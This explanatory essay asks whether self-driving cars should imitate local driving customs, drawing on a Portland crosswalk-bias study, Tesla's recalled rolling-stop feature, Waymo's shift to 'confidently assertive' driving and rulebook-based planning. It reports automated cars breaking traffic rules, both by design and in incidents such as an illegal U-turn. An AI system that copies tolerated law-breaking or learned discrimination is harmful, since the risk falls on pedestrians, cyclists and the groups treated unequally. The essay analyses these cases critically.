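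*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's behaviour reflects impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as their values, and that an observer can't separate these from the choices alone. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may think the sign is pointless, be late for work, or feel hurried by the van behind.

Sanctions add information, but only from people who can react. A driver stuck behind a car that has stopped for a pedestrian can honk, but a pedestrian can do very little when a car drives past without stopping. A robot that learned only from honking might conclude that stopping for pedestrians breaks the local norm.

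### Sorting habits by who pays

When deciding whether a robot should copy a local habit, it helps to consider what happens if it does, what happens if it doesn't, and who is worse off in each case.

| Habit | Example | Cost of ignoring it | Cost of copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary coordination | Passing on the right | Confusion or collisions for everyone | None |
| Courtesy | Letting a car in from a side road | Delay and annoyance for whoever expected it | A few seconds for the passengers and the cars behind |
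| Tolerated law-breaking | Rolling through a stop sign on an empty street | Delay for the drivers behind, and perhaps a rear-end crash | Extra risk, mostly for people on foot or on bicycles |
| Harmful or discriminatory practice | Stopping less often for Black pedestrians | A few seconds for the passengers and the cars behind | Delay and danger for one group of people |

A robot should copy arbitrary coordination conventions as soon as it is sure what they are, and it should usually copy courtesies. Tolerated law-breaking is harder to judge, because drivers get most of the benefit while people outside the cars bear much of the risk. A robot clearly should not copy discrimination, but discrimination can be difficult to spot in recordings.

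The same manoeuvre can belong in more than one row. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", a Boston habit of turning left in front of oncoming traffic as soon as the light goes green. If the oncoming driver knows the custom and waits, this is close to a courtesy. If someone is crossing the side street, the turn puts at risk a person who had no part in the arrangement. A self-driving car in Boston needs to expect this turn from other drivers, even if it never makes the turn itself.

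### What a cloned driver would inherit in Portland

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested whether drivers in Portland, Oregon, treated Black and White pedestrians differently. They recruited three Black and three White men in their twenties, matched for height and build, and dressed them in grey shirts and khaki trousers. One at a time, the men stepped up to the kerb at a marked crossing without traffic lights, turned slightly towards the traffic and waited until a driver clearly gave way. Observers out of the drivers' sight recorded 88 usable crossings involving 168 drivers.

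| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that passed first | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Average wait | 7.40 s | 9.79 s |
| First car stopped | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Two or more cars passed | 22.2% | 45.2% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for the first car. Most of the gap arose after the first driver had failed to stop. Judging from the percentages, when one car drove past a White pedestrian, another did too about half the time. For Black pedestrians this happened nearly nine times in ten, although each of these figures is based on only about 20 crossings. Goddard and colleagues suggest that later drivers may have judged what was normal from the first driver's behaviour. If so, they learned a bad local norm from a single observation.

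The size of the gap is uncertain because the study used only six pedestrians and one crossing. The analysis treats each attempt to cross as separate evidence, but each man crossed about 15 times. If one of them tended to stand further from the kerb, his habit would look like an effect of race. The matching and the scripted behaviour make this less likely but can't rule it out.

None of these drivers broke the law by driving on. Oregon requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing, so the study measured courtesy. A self-driving car that checked every action against the traffic code would therefore detect no violation.

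If each approaching driver decides independently and stops with probability *p*, an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* cars will pass before one stops. The Portland averages then correspond to a *p* of about 51% for White pedestrians and 33% for Black pedestrians. A network trained on camera footage of this crossing would predict the drivers better if it reproduced that difference. It would not need race labels, because skin colour in the images would help it predict braking. More footage would only make its estimate of the difference more precise.

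Designers could give the network each pedestrian's position and speed but not their appearance. It would then learn one stopping rate for everyone at the crossing, though it might still learn to stop less often in some neighbourhoods if local drivers do. Designers can test the car directly by running the same simulated scene many times, changing only the pedestrian's appearance, and checking that the car stops equally often.

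### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's cars in San Francisco used to drive more politely than the human drivers around them. In WHRO's interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that a Waymo always let the other car go first when they reached a four-way stop at the same time.

In 2025 Waymo made its cars more assertive. SFist reported in June that they had begun to roll forward at crossings once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as many human drivers do, though this is technically against the rules. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argued that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because it does what other people on the road expect. His colleague Chris Ludwick said in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*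 (Bindley, 2025) that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that making them "confidently assertive" was necessary for the company to expand in such a busy city.

Bindley collected accounts of the new style. One driver saw two Waymos ahead change lanes together in a tunnel where the driver had never seen anyone do so. Another Waymo avoided waiting for its turn at a four-way stop by moving off alongside the car next to it, then changed lanes without signalling. In San Bruno, police pulled over a Waymo after watching it make a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. California police could not cite a driverless car at the time, but the state's 2026 regulations allow them to.

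Some residents liked the change. One regular passenger now takes Waymos downtown, where they used to get stuck behind double-parked vehicles, though she finds that they sometimes pass other cars very closely. Marc Schreiber preferred the old style. A Waymo had begun to accelerate as soon as he passed in front of it on a crossing. Cossette Drossler had heard from a friend that a Waymo rolled through a stop sign, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. She rolls through stop signs herself when she thinks it is safe, but she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge the risk.

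The company also says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, which would make the U-turn a mistake. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents. A bystander can't tell whether a car broke a rule by mistake, because it had copied human drivers, or because engineers had given another rule priority.

Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, and had covered 100 million driverless miles. By the following April it was reporting 92% and 170 million miles. Many of the additional miles came after the change in style, so a large rise in serious crashes would probably have lowered the percentage. But the figures combine several cities and don't compare the old style with the new one. They also leave out near misses and encounters like Schreiber's. Margines said the more human behaviour had made the cars safer, but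 SFist had not seen the data behind this. Waymo could settle the question by running both styles on the same streets in the same weeks and counting how often other people had to brake or step back.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla had gone further and written a common traffic violation into its software. In October 2020 it gave some users of its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Beta), a feature that let the car pass through an all-way stop without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, lists the conditions:

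1. The owner had switched the feature on.
2. Every road into the junction had a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
6. It had a good enough view of the junction.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature through a software update. The stated risk was that entering the junction without stopping might make a collision more likely. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "there were no safety issues".

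Musk had a point about the ordinary case. A car at 5.6 mph that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 80 centimetres, or roughly 2 metres if it takes half a second to react. Few people who roll through stop signs are as careful as Tesla's seven conditions require. However, the conditions about other road users only work if the car detects those users. If the software misses a cyclist, the car will treat the junction as empty and roll through. A full stop gives the cameras more time to detect the cyclist, so the law helps most when the car's perception has failed.

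Tesla's feature also differs from the example Ludwick gave to defend Waymo. He said drivers must not cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line to get round it. The Waymo can't follow both rules in that situation, whereas nothing prevented a Tesla from stopping at an empty junction.

### Fitting in or obeying the law

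The best reason to match local practice is that people drive partly by predicting each other. If nearly everyone in a suburb rolls through a certain stop sign, the driver behind a self-driving car will expect it to roll too, and may be checking for traffic on the left when it stops. Excessive caution can also confuse people, as when the family in the Copenhagen study stepped out in front of a car that had stopped beside them. A fleet that holds up traffic may also lead other drivers to take risks when overtaking.

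The first argument for obeying the law is liability. A person who rolls through a stop sign decides to do so on the spot, often barely noticing, whereas a company decides in advance and in writing. After a crash, a list like Tesla's seven conditions would be evidence that the company had chosen to break the law.

It also matters who decides which habits a robot copies. Recordings of traffic show what drivers do at a stop sign, but the people who live beside the junction may have asked for the sign. A company that copies the drivers in effect sides with them against the residents. Censi and colleagues, who were developing self-driving cars themselves, wrote that engineers should not set the priorities that concern safety and liability. They wanted national and global regulations to set those priorities after an informed public debate.

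A company also repeats each choice across its whole fleet. Suppose each of the 53,822 recalled Teslas rolled through five stop signs a day, and each roll carried an extra one-in-ten-million chance of injuring somebody. One driver would cause one expected injury in about 5,500 years, while the fleet would cause nearly ten a year. Software faults spread the same way, which is why a single Waymo recall can cover thousands of cars. Edelman and colleagues describe agents that judge a norm by asking what would happen if everybody reasoned as they do, which is a practical question for a fleet with shared software.

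The argument for obeying the law seems stronger at a stop sign, where a self-driving car can get most of the benefits of fitting in without breaking any rule. It can brake early enough to warn the driver behind, stop briefly, and go promptly when its turn comes. Much of what made the old Waymos annoying was that they hesitated when it was their turn, which can be fixed legally. The choice is less clear on a freeway where everyone drives 10 mph over the limit, because a slower car forces others to change lanes around it. The argument for obeying the law is weakest behind the delivery truck, where strictly following one rule could leave the car stuck for hours.

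### Ranking the rules

Rulebooks, the ranked lists of rules that Censi and colleagues developed, can record such judgements. Each rule scores a whole outcome, including other people's movements, and a score of zero means full compliance. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that *y* breaks more badly.

Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. They could start with an international rulebook, add local rules for each region, and set further priorities until the car can always choose between paths. Censi and colleagues worked at nuTonomy, which used about 15 rules in its cars. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

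A rule can also contain a number learned from local drivers, such as how much room to leave when passing a parked vehicle. Censi and colleagues rank human safety at the top and learned rules like this near the bottom, and regard every other priority as open to discussion. Their method therefore allows designers to rank all local custom below the law, but does not require it. The case for obeying the law is a good reason to choose that ranking.

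Suppose a double-parked truck blocks a lane on a two-way street with a solid centre line. The car can wait, or it can cross the line and leave either 0.3 or 0.9 metres between itself and the truck. Local drivers usually leave 0.9 metres. The table gives each option's scores when the road ahead is clear, with the most important rule first.

| Rule | Wait | Pass, 0.3 m gap | Pass, 0.9 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
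| Hit nobody (predicted impact speed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't stay blocked (1 if blocked) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay behind the solid line (metres over it) | 0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Leave the usual local gap (metres short of 0.9) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

All three options tie on the first rule, and the second, about blockages, eliminates waiting. The car crosses the line because of that rule, not because of local custom. If an oncoming car appeared, both ways of passing would score badly on the first rule and the car would wait. It would also wait if the designers ranked the solid line above the blockage. In a slow-moving queue the car is not blocked, so it would stay on its side of the line even if local drivers often crossed it to overtake.

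Under the third rule, the car then passes the truck with the smaller gap, because that takes it 0.6 metres less over the solid line. The local habit of leaving more room has no effect, since a lower rule matters only when every higher rule is exactly tied. The designers could fix this by changing how the third rule measures a violation, scoring the line as simply crossed or not crossed. The two ways of passing would then tie, and the car would follow local custom and leave the wider gap. The designers could also add a minimum gap to the safety rules, in case the truck driver opens a door.

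Censi and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested their planner on passing a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when they ranked clearance above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when they reversed the order.

Ranking custom below safety and law would not have prevented the discrimination in Portland. A car that drives past someone waiting at the kerb hits nobody and, in Oregon, breaks no law, so it would do whatever it had learned from local drivers. A rule against discrimination would be difficult to add, because each score describes a single outcome and the bias only appears when someone compares many encounters. Requiring the car to stop for anyone waiting at a marked crossing whenever it safely can would be simpler. Goddard and colleagues similarly recommend signals that pedestrians can activate to require human drivers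 to stop.

### What British and UN rules require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle drives legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which leaves some room for mistakes and for cases like the delivery truck. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

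Neither test refers to local custom. Custom could still affect the comparison with human drivers, since a competent driver in London knows what other Londoners are likely to do. But a careful driver would not copy every local custom.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the vehicles must meet the standard of a competent driver and obey traffic rules, and manufacturers must monitor them in use. The rules come in two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own.

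Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of one text, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no numerical performance thresholds but requires each manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The other text also relies more on safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the proposal.

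That second text, the draft regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

One provision of the draft covers unreasonable disruption to traffic, which Waymo also cited in arguing for assertive driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal for guidance on this provision. The guidance would allow a car to join a motorway from a slip road, or wait to turn across traffic, even though others have to adjust their speed. It would protect ordinary give and take on the road, but it would not permit cars to copy local violations.

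Another British proposal comes closer to covering local custom. Under the version in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, "accounting for national specificities". Those specificities could include informal habits as well as speed limits. But this is a proposal for guidance, and it refers to national differences, whereas the Massachusetts left is a regional habit.

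Even the written law is hard to comply with in every country. In a separate regulation on driver-assistance systems, the United Nations acknowledged that full compliance with varied national traffic rules might not be achievable and relied on the driver to make up for it, which is not an option in a driverless car. GlobalAutoRegs describes a Chinese method with 398 criteria for testing whether automated vehicles follow the traffic rules of the country where they operate. A manufacturer can check a car against such a list because the rules are written down. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, calls the framework a first version that will continue to evolve (Beedham and Bansal, 2026, *UN adopts the first global regulation allowing fully autonomous vehicles*).

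### How machines change the habits they join

Robots that arrive in large numbers also change what everyone else observes. Edelman and colleagues warn that widespread use of "norm-blind agents", which pursue their goals without recognising norms, could weaken the informal understandings that hold society together. Their examples include self-driving cars, as well as AI workers and moderators.

In Bicchieri's account of norms, people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it, which suggests how this could happen. Suppose drivers will stop for waiting pedestrians if at least 60% of the cars they see do so, and 70% of human drivers currently stop. If a fifth of the traffic is machines that never stop for pedestrians, the share that stops falls to 56%, and human drivers begin to abandon the norm. If the machines always stop, the share rises to 76%. Silly rules are especially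 vulnerable to this erosion, because a machine that considers only direct benefits has no reason to follow them.

Machines can also weaken a norm by being too accommodating. If Waymo's cars always let the other car go first at a four-way stop, drivers learn that they don't have to wait their turn around them. This may have been a good reason to make the cars more assertive.

The points above rest on arguments and simple models, and the same reasoning suggests that machines could improve local habits. Suppose one car in five in Portland were a machine that always stopped, and human drivers behaved as before. If each driver decides independently, as assumed earlier, the average number of cars passing a Black pedestrian would fall from 2.02 to 1.15, and the number passing a White pedestrian from 0.98 to 0.66. The gap would shrink from about one car to about half a car, and it might shrink further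 if drivers follow the example of the car in front.

Self-driving cars that copied the Portland drivers would leave the gap as it was, and could make it last longer. Even if human drivers became fairer, the fleet would keep driving like the people in the old recordings until someone retrained it. New recordings would include the fleet's own driving, so a company that didn't filter this out would train its cars partly on their own behavior.

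Researchers could measure these effects by filming crossings and four-way stops before a robotaxi service opens and again a year later, along with similar junctions in a city that has no robotaxis. They would need to count only human drivers' behaviour towards other people, because the robotaxis' own stops could make local drivers look more considerate than they were.
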